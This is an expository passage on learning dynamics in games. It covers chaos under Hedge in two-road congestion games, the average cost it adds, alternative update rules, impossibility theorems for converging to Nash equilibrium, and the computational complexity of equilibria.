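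| Round | Share on road 1 | Cost of road 1 | Cost of road 2 | Average cost paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.02% | 0.730 | 2.698 | 1.261 |
| 2 | 99.998% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 99.71% | 0.997 | 0.029 | 0.994 |
| Average | 90.91% | 0.909 | 0.909 | 1.085 |

We can check this with the log ratio, which starts at 0.996. Each update adds 5 × (cost of road 2 − cost of road 1). The first update adds 9.839, and the next two subtract 4.999 and 4.840, which brings the log ratio back to 0.996. Undoing the first increase takes two rounds because road 2's cost is never more than 1 below road 1's, so each update can subtract at most 5.

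This cycle is real and not an effect of rounding. Three rounds of Hedge take a start of 73% to 73.2%, which is above the start, and a start of 74% to 64.8%, which is below it. The state after three rounds varies continuously with the starting point, so some start between 73% and 74% returns exactly to itself.

Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous map of an interval to itself has a cycle of three steps, it has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points, called a scrambled set, in which the orbits of any two different points come arbitrarily close to each other and then move apart again, infinitely often. A map with such a set is called Li–Yorke chaotic.

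The other cycles follow from the cycle in the table. Its three shares are the endpoints of two adjacent intervals, $I$ from 73.02% to 99.71% and $J$ from 99.71% to 99.998%. One update sends the endpoints of $I$ to 99.998% and 73.02%, so by continuity the image of $I$ covers both intervals. The same update sends the endpoints of $J$ to 73.02% and 99.71%, so the image of $J$ covers $I$.

An orbit can therefore visit the two intervals in any order, as long as every visit to $J$ is followed by one to $I$. The pattern $J, I, I, I, I$, repeated forever, gives a cycle of five rounds, and similar patterns give the other lengths. The number of patterns of length $n$ grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.618 per round. Chotibut and colleagues measure this kind of exponential growth by topological entropy and use it as a second criterion of chaos.

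Falniowski and Mertikopoulos outline why unequal roads always lead to chaos under Hedge. Suppose that $b < 1/2$, and start from a share $x$ between $3b - 1$ and $b$. Adding up three updates of the log ratio shows that the share after three rounds is below $x$ exactly when

$$x + f(x) + f(f(x)) > 3b ,$$

where $f$ is the update. At a very high rate, nearly everyone moves to the under-used road 1 in the first round, so $f(x)$ is close to 1 and the inequality holds. One round has then raised the share and three rounds have lowered it, which is enough for a three-round cycle to exist. Exchanging the roads covers $b > 1/2$. At $b = 1/2$ the argument fails, because no number lies strictly between $3b - 1$ and $b$.

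### What typical orbits do

Li and Yorke's theorem does not establish how common the chaotic orbits are. The three-round cycle at $\alpha = 5$ is repelling, since each pass through it multiplies a small deviation by about −8.3. Starting from 73.00% instead of 73.02% leads to 71.6% after six rounds. At $\alpha = 3.5$, a three-round cycle with shares of 75.5%, 99.9% and 97.3% attracts nearby states. The theorem applies there too, so an uncountable scrambled set exists alongside the attracting cycle.

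*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* describes typical orbits by the fraction of time they spend in each part of the state space. If these fractions are the same for every starting point in a set of positive volume, they can define a natural invariant measure. This measure determines the long-run average of any continuous quantity, such as the cost or the regret, even if nobody can predict the state on a given day.

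The paper finds that in two-road games, some parameters give a single attracting cycle and others give chaotic motion spread over one or more intervals. There can also be two attractors at once. At $a = 26$ and $b = 0.3868$, for example, a cycle of four rounds and a cycle of six rounds both attract nearby states, so where the drivers end up depends on the starting traffic. Numerical diagrams suggest that for some $a$ between 27 and 27.01, two separate chaotic regimes coexist. For the quadratic map, a simpler, much-studied system, Mikhail Lyubich proved that almost every parameter gives either an attracting cycle or a measure spread over intervals. The same result for Hedge on two roads is still a conjecture.

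Very high rates can make typical orbits simple again. If the equilibrium share is a fraction $k/n$ in lowest terms, then at high enough rates a cycle of $n$ rounds attracts almost every starting point. For the two example roads, $n$ is 11. At $\alpha = 20$, more than 99.99% of drivers take road 1 for ten rounds, and more than 99.99% take road 2 in the eleventh. During the ten rounds on road 1, the log ratio falls by 20 per round, from about 190 to about −10. The round on road 2, where the delay is 10, raises it by 200.

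The three-round cycle still exists at $\alpha = 20$, so the scrambled set does too, but an observer would almost never see either. Li–Yorke chaos is therefore a weaker finding than its name suggests. Calling a traffic pattern unpredictable also requires knowing what typical orbits do.

### Average traffic and average cost

In the three-round cycle, the average share on road 1 is 10/11, exactly the equilibrium share. This holds for every orbit that starts with both roads in use. As in matching pennies, adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives the average share

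$$\bar x = \frac{10}{11} - \frac{p_T - p_0}{11\,\alpha\,T} .$$

Over a full cycle, $p_T = p_0$, so the correction is zero. For other orbits, the correction tends to zero if $p$ stays bounded. $p$ falls by less than $\alpha$ when the share is above equilibrium and rises by less than $10\alpha$ when it is below. So $p$ eventually stays between $\ln 10 - \alpha$ and $\ln 10 + 10\alpha$, and the correction shrinks like $1/T$.

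Each road's cost is linear in its traffic, so both roads also cost 0.909 on average. Yet the average driver in the cycle pays 1.085, or 19% more than at equilibrium. The reason is that more drivers are on a road when it is crowded than when it is empty. At share $x$, the average cost paid is

$$x^2 + 10(1-x)^2 = \frac{10}{11} + 11\left(x - \frac{10}{11}\right)^2 .$$

The extra cost is 11 times the variance of the share over time. It is also the average driver's regret per round, because a driver who stayed on either road throughout would have an average cost of only 0.909.

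| Learning rate | Shares on road 1 | Average cost paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 0.909 |
| 2.5 | 85.5%, 96.3% | 0.941 |
| 3.5 | 75.5%, 99.9%, 97.3% | 1.041 |
| 5 (repelling cycle) | 73.0%, 99.998%, 99.7% | 1.085 |
| 20 | ten rounds above 99.99%, one below 0.01% | 1.818 |

For any two roads with costs $s_1 x$ and $s_2(1-x)$, Chotibut and colleagues show that the ratio of the average cost to the lowest possible cost is

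$$1 + \frac{\text{variance of } x}{b(1-b)} .$$

A share with mean $b$ has a variance of at most $b(1-b)$, so the cost can at most double. It nearly doubles at $\alpha = 20$. Computer scientists usually measure the inefficiency of such a game by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. The only equilibrium here is also the lowest-cost state, so the ratio is 1 and does not reflect the added cost.

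With more steeply rising delays, the losses can be much greater. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, consider two identical roads whose cost is the $d$-th power of their traffic. For a population of mass 1, the even split is stable as long as

$$\alpha < \frac{2^{d+1}}{d} .$$

Above this value, typical orbits converge to a two-round cycle. As the rate increases, nearly all drivers take the same road and switch together. Each driver's cost is then close to 1 instead of $(1/2)^d$, so the ratio of average to optimal cost approaches $2^d$. With $d = 4$, the threshold is 8 and the ratio approaches 16. By comparison, the largest price of anarchy for costs of degree $d$ in games with a continuum of drivers grows more slowly than $d$.

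### More traffic has the same effect as a higher rate

A learning rate that lets Hedge reach equilibrium in light traffic may fail to do so in heavy traffic. If delays grow linearly with traffic, having $N$ times as many drivers makes all differences in delay $N$ times as large, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate $\alpha$ by $N$. With $\alpha = 1$, traffic on the two example roads reaches equilibrium as long as the total stays below 2.2. Chotibut and colleagues call such a limit the carrying capacity of the network. When delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, doubling the traffic has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 16.

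Drivers could avoid the instability by lowering their learning rate over time. If the amount of traffic is fixed, any learning rate that tends to zero eventually falls below the threshold, though this can take a long time in a large network. If traffic grows in proportion to the square root of time, it offsets a learning rate that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, and the system can remain chaotic forever. As evidence that slow convergence matters in practice, Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices choose among three wireless networks. In these simulations, Hedge and a variant of it failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule.

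Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that a well-chosen learning rate makes convergence fast, but object that choosing it requires knowing the total traffic and the shape of the delay curves. They also cite 2025 work by Bielawski and colleagues in which chaos persists even when groups of agents learn at different rates.

The outcome depends just as much on the assumption that every driver reconsiders in every round. Suppose instead that only a fraction $q$ of drivers reconsider, choosing according to the Hedge distribution, while the rest keep their routes. On the two example roads, the multiplier becomes $1 - \tfrac{10}{11}\alpha q$, so at $\alpha = 5$ the equilibrium is stable if fewer than 44% of drivers reconsider at a time. The results on chaos therefore apply better to software that updates all routes at once than to commuters who seldom change their habits.

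The first proofs of cycles and chaos under Hedge in congestion games concerned only two drivers. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) let them choose between two identical roads, each with a cost equal to half its number of users. With $\alpha = 10$ and both drivers starting with the same probabilities, almost every orbit approaches a cycle in which each driver takes road 1 with probability 14.5% in one round and 85.5% in the next. When one road costs 1.4 times as much as the other, Palaiopanos and colleagues find a three-round cycle at $\alpha = 40$, which implies chaos.

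Both examples require the two drivers to start with exactly the same probabilities. The game with identical roads has the same dynamics as two-population Hawk–Dove at $\alpha = 5$, so two drivers whose starting probabilities differ even slightly end up on different roads, which is the best outcome for both. With a continuum of drivers in a single population, the state is one number, so chaos doesn't depend on two drivers starting with equal probabilities.

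### Three rules with the same continuous limit

As the learning rate approaches zero, Hedge, the linear update and straight-step imitation all approach the replicator equation, under which every mixed population on the two roads converges to equilibrium. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared the three rules at larger rates, in games where two randomly matched agents do better by choosing different strategies. In these games, Hedge and imitation behave exactly as they do on two roads with linear costs.

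| Equilibrium share | Linear update | Imitation | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 or above 2/3 | converges | converges | chaotic at high rates |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | converges | becomes unstable at large steps | chaotic at high rates, except at 1/2 |
| between 44.4% and 55.6% | converges | chaotic near the largest permitted step | chaotic at high rates, except at 1/2 |

Imitation and Hedge become unstable at the same value, $a = 2/(b(1-b))$, because both have the same multiplier at equilibrium. But the imitation rule is only defined while its linear steps keep every share nonnegative. When $b$ is at least one half, this requires $a \le 4/b^2$, which is below the instability threshold if $b > 2/3$. On the two example roads, the largest permitted $\alpha$ is 0.44, far below the threshold of 2.2.

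When the equilibrium is close to an even split, imitation can become chaotic at a lower $a$ than Hedge. At $b = 0.45$, the equilibrium loses stability at $a \approx 8.1$ under both rules. The second period doubling comes at about 10.5 under imitation and 25 under Hedge, and three-round cycles appear at about 12.5 and 55.5, respectively. When the split is exactly even, imitation can still become chaotic, but Hedge never goes beyond a two-round cycle.

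The linear update's effective rate depends on the constant in the payoffs, and Falniowski and Mertikopoulos use payoffs that are never negative. For the two example roads, these are $10(1-x)$ on road 1 and $x$ on road 2, which have the same difference as the original payoffs. The linear update then changes the ratio of traffic on the two roads to

$$\frac{\hat x}{1 - \hat x} = \frac{x}{1-x}\cdot\frac{1 + 10\alpha(1-x)}{1 + \alpha x} .$$

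As $\alpha$ grows, the last fraction approaches $10(1-x)/x$, so the new ratio approaches the equilibrium ratio of 10. A very high rate therefore takes the population almost straight to equilibrium, whatever its starting point. At $\alpha = 5$, one step from 73% leads to 89.4%. Under Hedge, the corresponding factor is $e^{\alpha(10 - 11x)}$, which grows without limit and causes the overshoot. With the original payoffs $-x$ and $-10(1-x)$, the linear update requires $\alpha < 0.1$ to keep all its factors positive, which rules out such large steps.

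Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that in congestion games with finitely many players, the linear update lowers the expected potential in every round until it reaches a fixed point. This holds for any learning rates that keep all the update's factors positive, even if the rates differ between players. If the fixed points are isolated, an orbit that starts with every strategy in use converges to a Nash equilibrium.

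Their proof uses an inequality by Leonard Baum and John Eagon about polynomials with non-negative coefficients, whose variables are probabilities. If one multiplies each variable by the polynomial's partial derivative with respect to it, and rescales the results to sum to 1 for each player, the value of the polynomial goes up unless nothing changes. Palaiopanos and colleagues construct such a polynomial from a constant minus the expected potential. For player $i$ with learning rate $\alpha_i$, its partial derivative with respect to the probability of strategy $j$ is

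$$\frac{1}{\alpha_i} - (\text{expected cost of } j) .$$

The linear update multiplies by this and rescales, so the expected potential must fall. The same inequality underlies the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting statistical models to sequences such as recorded speech.

Natural selection follows a similar rule. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues showed in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014) that when selection is weak, a sexually reproducing population can be described as a game between genes. Each gene is a player, its variants (alleles) are the strategies, and all genes receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. Avramopoulos contrasts this with the simpler model behind the single-population linear update, in which organisms reproduce asexually but payoffs can be arbitrary.

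If the alleles of different genes combine independently, as they nearly do under weak selection, the population's mean fitness is a polynomial in the allele frequencies with non-negative coefficients. Its partial derivative with respect to an allele's frequency is the average fitness of the organisms that carry that allele. Selection multiplies each allele's frequency by this average and rescales. Baum and Eagon's inequality implies that mean fitness in this model rises in every generation until the allele frequencies stop changing.

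## Can another update rule have only Nash equilibria as fixed points?

Yes, a rule that lets agents take up unused strategies can have only Nash equilibria as fixed points. Hedge has other fixed points because it multiplies shares, so a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero however well it would do. But even when a rule's fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria, play can still move away from them, and nobody knows an easily computed rule that leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

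### Rules that bring back absent strategies

In the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic, agents switch to strategies that pay more than their population's average, whether or not anyone uses them. Let

$$E^i_j(X) = \max\{0,\; F^i_j(X) - \bar F^i(X)\}$$

be the excess payoff of strategy $j$. The shares follow

$$\dot X^i_j = \omega_i\,E^i_j(X) - X^i_j \sum_{k \in S_i} E^i_k(X) .$$

The first term has no factor $X^i_j$, so an absent strategy with an above-average payoff appears at once. In an all-dove population, hawks would earn 1 more than the average, so their share starts to rise from zero at rate 1.

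> The rest points of the BNN dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria.

At a Nash equilibrium, all strategies in use earn the highest available payoff, which is then also the average. No strategy has an excess payoff, so the state does not change. Conversely, take a rest point and let $S$ be the sum of the excess payoffs in population $i$. If $S$ were positive, the equation would give $X^i_j = \omega_i E^i_j / S$, so the population would use only strategies that earn more than its average. That is impossible, because the average is taken over the strategies in use. So $S = 0$ and no strategy earns more than the average. The strategies in use then all earn exactly the average, and the state is a Nash equilibrium.

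The step-by-step version,

$$\hat X^i_j = \frac{X^i_j + \alpha\,\omega_i E^i_j(X)}{1 + \alpha \sum_k E^i_k(X)} ,$$

has the same fixed points. With $\alpha = 1$, it gives a short proof that equilibria exist. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map of the state space to itself has a fixed point, and here every fixed point is an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues trace the dynamic back to Nash's own existence proof and point out that it cycles in some games.

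The Smith dynamic, which comes from traffic research, uses pairwise comparisons. Agents move from strategy $k$ to strategy $j$ at a rate equal to the payoff difference, if $j$ pays more:

$$\dot X^i_j = \sum_k X^i_k \max\{0, F^i_j - F^i_k\} - X^i_j \sum_k \max\{0, F^i_k - F^i_j\} .$$

No agent leaves a strategy with the highest payoff, so at a rest point no agent can be switching to it either. This means that no agent uses a worse strategy.

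Lahkar and Sandholm (2008), in *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games*, study a third rule, which Nagurney and Zhang introduced in 1997. The state moves in the feasible direction closest to the payoff vector. While every strategy is in use, each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average payoff of all strategies. At the boundary, the rule excludes directions that would make a share negative. The state is at rest when the payoff vector makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every feasible direction, which is the variational inequality for Nash equilibrium.

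In Lahkar and Sandholm's account of individual behaviour, agents reconsider a strategy more often when fewer people use it. Unlike Hedge, the dynamic can reduce a strategy's share to zero in finite time and later raise it again.

All three rules need more information than imitation does. A driver can imitate others by watching them, but has to learn the delay on an empty road in some other way.

The three rules share their rest points, but not their behaviour nearby. In matching pennies, let $u$ and $v$ again be the amounts by which the two shares of heads exceed one half. Under the projection dynamic, $\dot u = 2v$ and $\dot v = -2u$, so the state circles the even split forever. Under the BNN dynamic, to second order,

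$$\dot u = v - 4u|v|, \qquad \dot v = -u - 4|u|v ,$$

and $u^2 + v^2$ falls at the rate $8|uv|(|u| + |v|)$. The state spirals inwards, but ever more slowly. In the step-by-step version, the usual overshoot wins close to the equilibrium, and for small $\alpha$ the state ends up on a loop with a radius of about $0.3\alpha$.

### Adding mutation to Hedge

A smaller change to Hedge is to let a fraction $\mu$ of the population pick a new strategy at random after every update. For one population of mass 1, let $G_j$ be the growth factor of strategy $j$ under Hedge, and let $c_j > 0$ be the probability that a mutant picks strategy $j$. Then

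$$\hat X_j = (1-\mu)\,X_j\,G_j(X) + \mu\,c_j ,$$

and at a fixed point

$$X_j = \frac{\mu\,c_j}{1 - (1-\mu)\,G_j(X)} .$$

Every strategy is therefore in use at every fixed point. The denominator must be positive, so no growth factor exceeds $1/(1-\mu)$. If a sequence of fixed points converges as $\mu$ goes to zero, then no strategy has a growth factor above one at the limit. The growth factors of the strategies in use there average one, so they all equal one, and the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

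Not every Nash equilibrium is such a limit. For example, all-A is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which B always earns 1, while A earns 1 against A and 0 against B. Once any B players are present, they earn more than A players, and mutation keeps introducing them, so for small $\mu$ there is no fixed point near all-A.

For the two roads with costs $x$ and $10(1-x)$, suppose that mutants choose either road with probability 1/2. The fixed points at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ disappear. Near the equilibrium at 10/11, one round of Hedge corrects a deviation $u$ by $\tfrac{10}{11}\alpha u$, while mutation lowers $x$ by about $\mu(\tfrac{10}{11} - \tfrac12) = \tfrac{9}{22}\mu$. The two balance when road 1 has lost a share of

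$$0.45\,\frac{\mu}{\alpha} .$$

With $\mu = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 1$, the exact fixed point is 90.5% instead of 90.9%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 87.7%, because a lower learning rate weakens selection relative to mutation. Hedge's fixed points therefore depend on the learning rate when there is mutation, though not otherwise.

### Adding a pull towards a reference mixture

Another variant subtracts a penalty from each payoff for straying from a reference mixture $r$, which gives every strategy a positive share. With a strength $\tau > 0$, Hedge uses $F_j(X) - \tau \ln(X_j/r_j)$ in place of $F_j(X)$, so that

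$$\hat X_j \;\propto\; X_j^{\,1-\alpha\tau}\; r_j^{\,\alpha\tau}\; e^{\alpha F_j(X)} .$$

If $r$ is even, the penalty rewards entropy. At a fixed point with every strategy in use, the adjusted payoffs are equal, which means

$$X_j = \frac{r_j\,e^{F_j(X)/\tau}}{\sum_k r_k\,e^{F_k(X)/\tau}} .$$

Economists call this a logit or quantal response equilibrium when $r$ is uniform. The average payoff is at most $\tau \ln(1/r_m)$ below that of the best strategy $m$, so a weak pull (small $\tau$) gives a state close to a Nash equilibrium.

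On the two roads with an even reference, the fixed point solves $10 - 11x = \tau \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$:

| Strength $\tau$ | Share on road 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 89.0% |
| 1 | 78.9% |

These shares are the same at every learning rate. But the pull lowers the learning rate at which overshooting starts, from 2.2 to about 0.71 when $\tau = 1$, because it moves traffic towards the middle, where a difference in delay changes the shares more.

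When $\alpha\tau < 1$, this variant can't bring back absent strategies, because zero to a positive power is zero, but it does help rare ones. With $\alpha\tau = 0.1$ and a reference split evenly between two equally good strategies, one update raises a share of one in a million to about four in a million, and the next raises it to about fourteen in a million.

The pull can also stabilise a mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies with an even reference, the equilibrium stays where it is and the multipliers become $1 - \alpha\tau \pm i\alpha$. Their modulus is below 1 when

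$$\alpha < \frac{2\tau}{1+\tau^2} ,$$

so Hedge now converges from nearby states at small learning rates. In two-population Hawk–Dove, the multipliers at the even split are $1 - \alpha\tau \pm \alpha/2$, and the equilibrium remains unstable unless $\tau$ exceeds 1/2.

In zero-sum games, one can remove the bias by repeatedly moving the reference. Suppose play has settled at the adjusted fixed point $X$, and let $X^*$ be a Nash equilibrium. Then $F_j(X)$ equals $\tau \ln(X_j/r_j)$ plus a constant for each player, which gives

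$$0 \le (X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = \tau\,\bigl[RE(X^*, r) - RE(X^*, X) - RE(X, r)\bigr] .$$

So $X$ is closer to equilibrium in relative entropy than $r$ was, unless $X = r$. Repeating the procedure with $X$ as the next reference leads to an exact equilibrium.

### Optimistic Hedge

Optimistic Hedge guesses that payoffs will change in the next round by as much as they did in the last one. With $X'$ for the previous state, the update is

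$$\hat X^i_j \;\propto\; X^i_j\,\exp\bigl\{\alpha\,\bigl(2F^i_j(X) - F^i_j(X')\bigr)\bigr\} .$$

If the state does not change, the exponent is $\alpha F^i_j(X)$, as in ordinary Hedge. The fixed points are therefore the same, including those that are not Nash equilibria, but their stability can differ. At a fixed point with every strategy in use, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the replicator equation now gives two multipliers $m$, the solutions of

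$$m^2 - (1 + 2\alpha\lambda)\,m + \alpha\lambda = 0 .$$

In matching pennies, $\lambda = \pm i$. For $\alpha \le 1/2$, the larger multiplier satisfies

$$|m|^2 = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\alpha^2}}{2} < 1 ,$$

so the even split attracts nearby states. (It continues to do so up to $\alpha = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$.) At $\alpha = 0.1$, deviations shrink by about 27% per turn, whereas under ordinary Hedge they grow by 37%.

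Optimism does not stabilize a fixed point if $\lambda$ is a positive real number. The left-hand side of the equation is then $-\alpha\lambda < 0$ at $m = 1$ and positive for large $m$, so one multiplier is above 1. The even split of two-population Hawk–Dove has an eigenvalue of 1/2, so it remains unstable at every learning rate.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example of the same limitation. Two four-player games have the same payoff matrices and mixed equilibrium, but differ in whose choices affect whom. An anticipatory version of the replicator equation can reach the equilibrium in one game but not in the other, where the ordinary replicator equation has a positive real eigenvalue.

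*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) offers an economic interpretation of which mixed equilibria players can learn. It removes from each player's payoff whatever depends only on the others' choices. For the simple uncoupled rules it studies, players can converge to a mixed equilibrium only if no joint deviation would raise all of their remaining payoffs. At the even split of Hawk–Dove, if the two shares of hawks fall short of one half by $u$ and $v$, each player's remaining payoff is a constant minus $2uv$. Both players gain by deviating in opposite directions, so they cannot converge to this equilibrium under these rules. In matching pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the even split meets the condition.

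For zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2018 that optimistic Hedge has last-iterate convergence if the learning rate is small enough, meaning that the strategies themselves converge and not just their time averages. This convergence can be extremely slow. Yang Cai, Gabriele Farina and colleagues showed in 2024 that for any number of rounds, there is a zero-sum game with two strategies per player in which the players' possible gains from deviating are still above a fixed constant. All rules that forget old payoffs too slowly have this problem.

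In 2025 Cai, Haipeng Luo and colleagues found a way around it. Each player actually plays the running average of the strategies that optimistic Hedge has prescribed so far. Because payoffs are linear, the payoffs against the opponent's latest prescribed strategy $y_t$ follow from the payoffs against the averages $\bar y_t$ and $\bar y_{t-1}$:

$$F(y_t) = t\,F(\bar y_t) - (t-1)\,F(\bar y_{t-1}) .$$

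Players can therefore run optimistic Hedge in the background while playing the averages. In zero-sum games, the possible gain from deviating in round $t$ then shrinks like $1/t$.

### Why uncoupled rules cannot always succeed

All the rules so far are uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies but not on the other players' payoff functions. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game.

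Their theorem concerns families of games in which every game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and rules given by continuously differentiable differential equations. They call a rule Nash-convergent on a family if, in every game of the family, the equilibrium is a rest point, every orbit converges to it, and all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have negative real parts. They give examples of games and show that if a family contains all games close to one of these examples, no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent on that family.

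One of these is a game by James Jordan with three players in a circle. Each has two options and wants to choose differently from the next player. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for choosing the first option when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the reverse, and nothing for a match. If $x_i$ is the probability of player $i$'s first option, player 3 is indifferent when $a_3(1 - x_1) = x_1$. Player 1's equilibrium probability is therefore

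$$x_1^* = \frac{a_3}{1 + a_3} ,$$

which depends only on player 3's payoffs.

In the game with all $a_i = 1$, everyone mixes evenly at equilibrium. If $a_3$ changes slightly, the equilibrium moves to $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for some $y$ near one half, and player 1's strategy must stay fixed there. But an uncoupled rule for player 1 can't depend on $a_3$, so player 1's strategy must also stay fixed at $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in the original game, for every $y$ near one half. The derivative of player 1's motion with respect to $x_1$ is therefore zero, and the same holds for the other players. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of these three derivatives, which is zero, so they can't all have negative real parts.

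*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the argument for another family of games. It makes explicit that having the equilibrium of every nearby game as a rest point of the rule is enough to make the eigenvalues add up to zero.

The Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic has only Nash equilibria as rest points, but it doesn't always converge to them. In Jordan's game its only rest point is the equilibrium, but the eigenvalues there are $-\tfrac12$ and about $\tfrac14 \pm 0.43i$, so almost every nearby orbit spirals away. In matching pennies it converges even though the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are $\pm i$. This doesn't meet Hart and Mas-Colell's definition of convergence, which requires an exponential rate, because the dynamic converges more slowly.

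Their theorem leaves several possibilities:

- A coupled rule such as $\dot x = x^* - x$ converges in every game of the family, but the players need to know all payoff functions to find $x^*$.
- Uncoupled rules can converge in special classes such as two-player zero-sum games and potential games. Knowing the class gives a player information about the others' payoffs.
- Uncoupled rules can lead to correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices depend on each other.
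- Players can use memory and chance. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that random experimentation and a memory of two rounds suffice to reach a pure Nash equilibrium, with probability one, whenever the game has one.

Optimistic Hedge also has a memory, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Mixed evolutionarily stable states are not counterexamples either, because they exist only in populations that affect their own payoffs.

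### A game that defeats coupled rules too

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the condition that rules be uncoupled. They consider any deterministic, continuous rule, in continuous or discrete time, that has every Nash equilibrium as a fixed point. Their definition of Nash-convergent is different. It requires a continuous function $V$ on the state space that falls along every orbit outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set. There is a game for which no such rule exists:

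| Payoffs (row player, column player) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. One can visit them in the order (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1) and return to (1,1), changing one player's strategy at a time. Every mixture of two consecutive cells is also an equilibrium, so the six cells and these mixtures form a closed ring of equilibria in the four-dimensional state space.

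Milionis and colleagues use the Conley index, a tool from topology, but a simpler version of the argument uses a soap film. Because the state space has no holes, a film can be stretched across the ring inside it. When the rule acts on every point of the film, the ring stays in place because its points are fixed. If $V$ existed, the rest of the film would end up in a thin tube around the ring. But a film that spans the ring cannot fit inside the tube, which has a hole in the middle, so $V$ cannot exist.

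The game depends on exact ties, which a small change to the payoffs would break. Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works for nondegenerate games, which have finitely many equilibria. The rule moves the state straight toward a chosen equilibrium $y$, at a speed proportional to the total amount the players could gain by switching. Every equilibrium is a fixed point because nobody could gain there, and the distance to $y$ serves as $V$.

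In the ring game, every orbit still converges to an equilibrium under the same rule. The rule does not meet Biggar and colleagues' definition because some orbits start right next to one point of the ring and travel to another, so $V$ could not have the same value at both. They stress that the theorem therefore does not rule out convergence in the ordinary sense, even in degenerate games.

Milionis and colleagues do not need exact ties to prove their result for approximate equilibria. Near the ring game, there is a set of games with positive volume in which no rule converges to the $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a fixed $\varepsilon$ by switching. This version assumes that every approximate equilibrium is a fixed point. The theorem does not cover random rules. Even jumping to a random state in every round eventually finds an approximate equilibrium, though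 it can take exponentially long.

### How hard the states are to compute

The rule that heads straight for an equilibrium requires someone to compute one first. For games with linear payoffs, the kinds of state differ greatly in difficulty:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a fixed point of Hedge | none, since every pure state is one |
| Find an equalizer or show that there is none | one linear program |
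| Find a Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| Decide whether a given state is an ESS | coNP-hard |

An equalizer is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium because one doesn't have to work out which strategies are in use.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994. Its basic problem is set in a huge directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A short program computes the neighbours of any node. Given one node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would solve every other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. P = PPAD would mean that polynomial-time algorithms exist for all these problems.

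Recognising an ESS is hard for a different reason. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, illustrates hard problems with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. We can turn this task into a question about evolutionary stability by making each user a strategy. Two friends earn 1 each when they meet. All other pairs of users earn 0, including a user and a copy of themselves. We then add a strategy 0 that earns $299/300$ against every user, and every strategy earns 0 against strategy 0.

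Now suppose everyone plays strategy 0 until a share $m$ of the population switches to users, distributed as $y$. With $B$ for the table of friendships,

$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = m^2\left(\tfrac{299}{300} - y\cdot By\right) .$$

A 1965 theorem by Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus gives the largest possible value of $y \cdot By$ as $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest group of mutual friends. The all-0 state is therefore an ESS if and only if no 300 users are all friends with one another. A fast test for evolutionary stability would also quickly decide whether such groups exist, which is an NP-complete problem.

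An approximate Nash equilibrium is easier to find than an exact one, provided the approximation is loose enough. For two-player games with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.3095 by switching. The previous best polynomial-time bound was 1/3. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof.

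*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that finding a Nash equilibrium to within a small enough constant error requires about $n^{\log n}$ steps in two-player games with $n$ strategies, assuming that PPAD's basic problem takes exponential time. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the lower bound to every constant error below 1, for games with a large enough fixed number of players.

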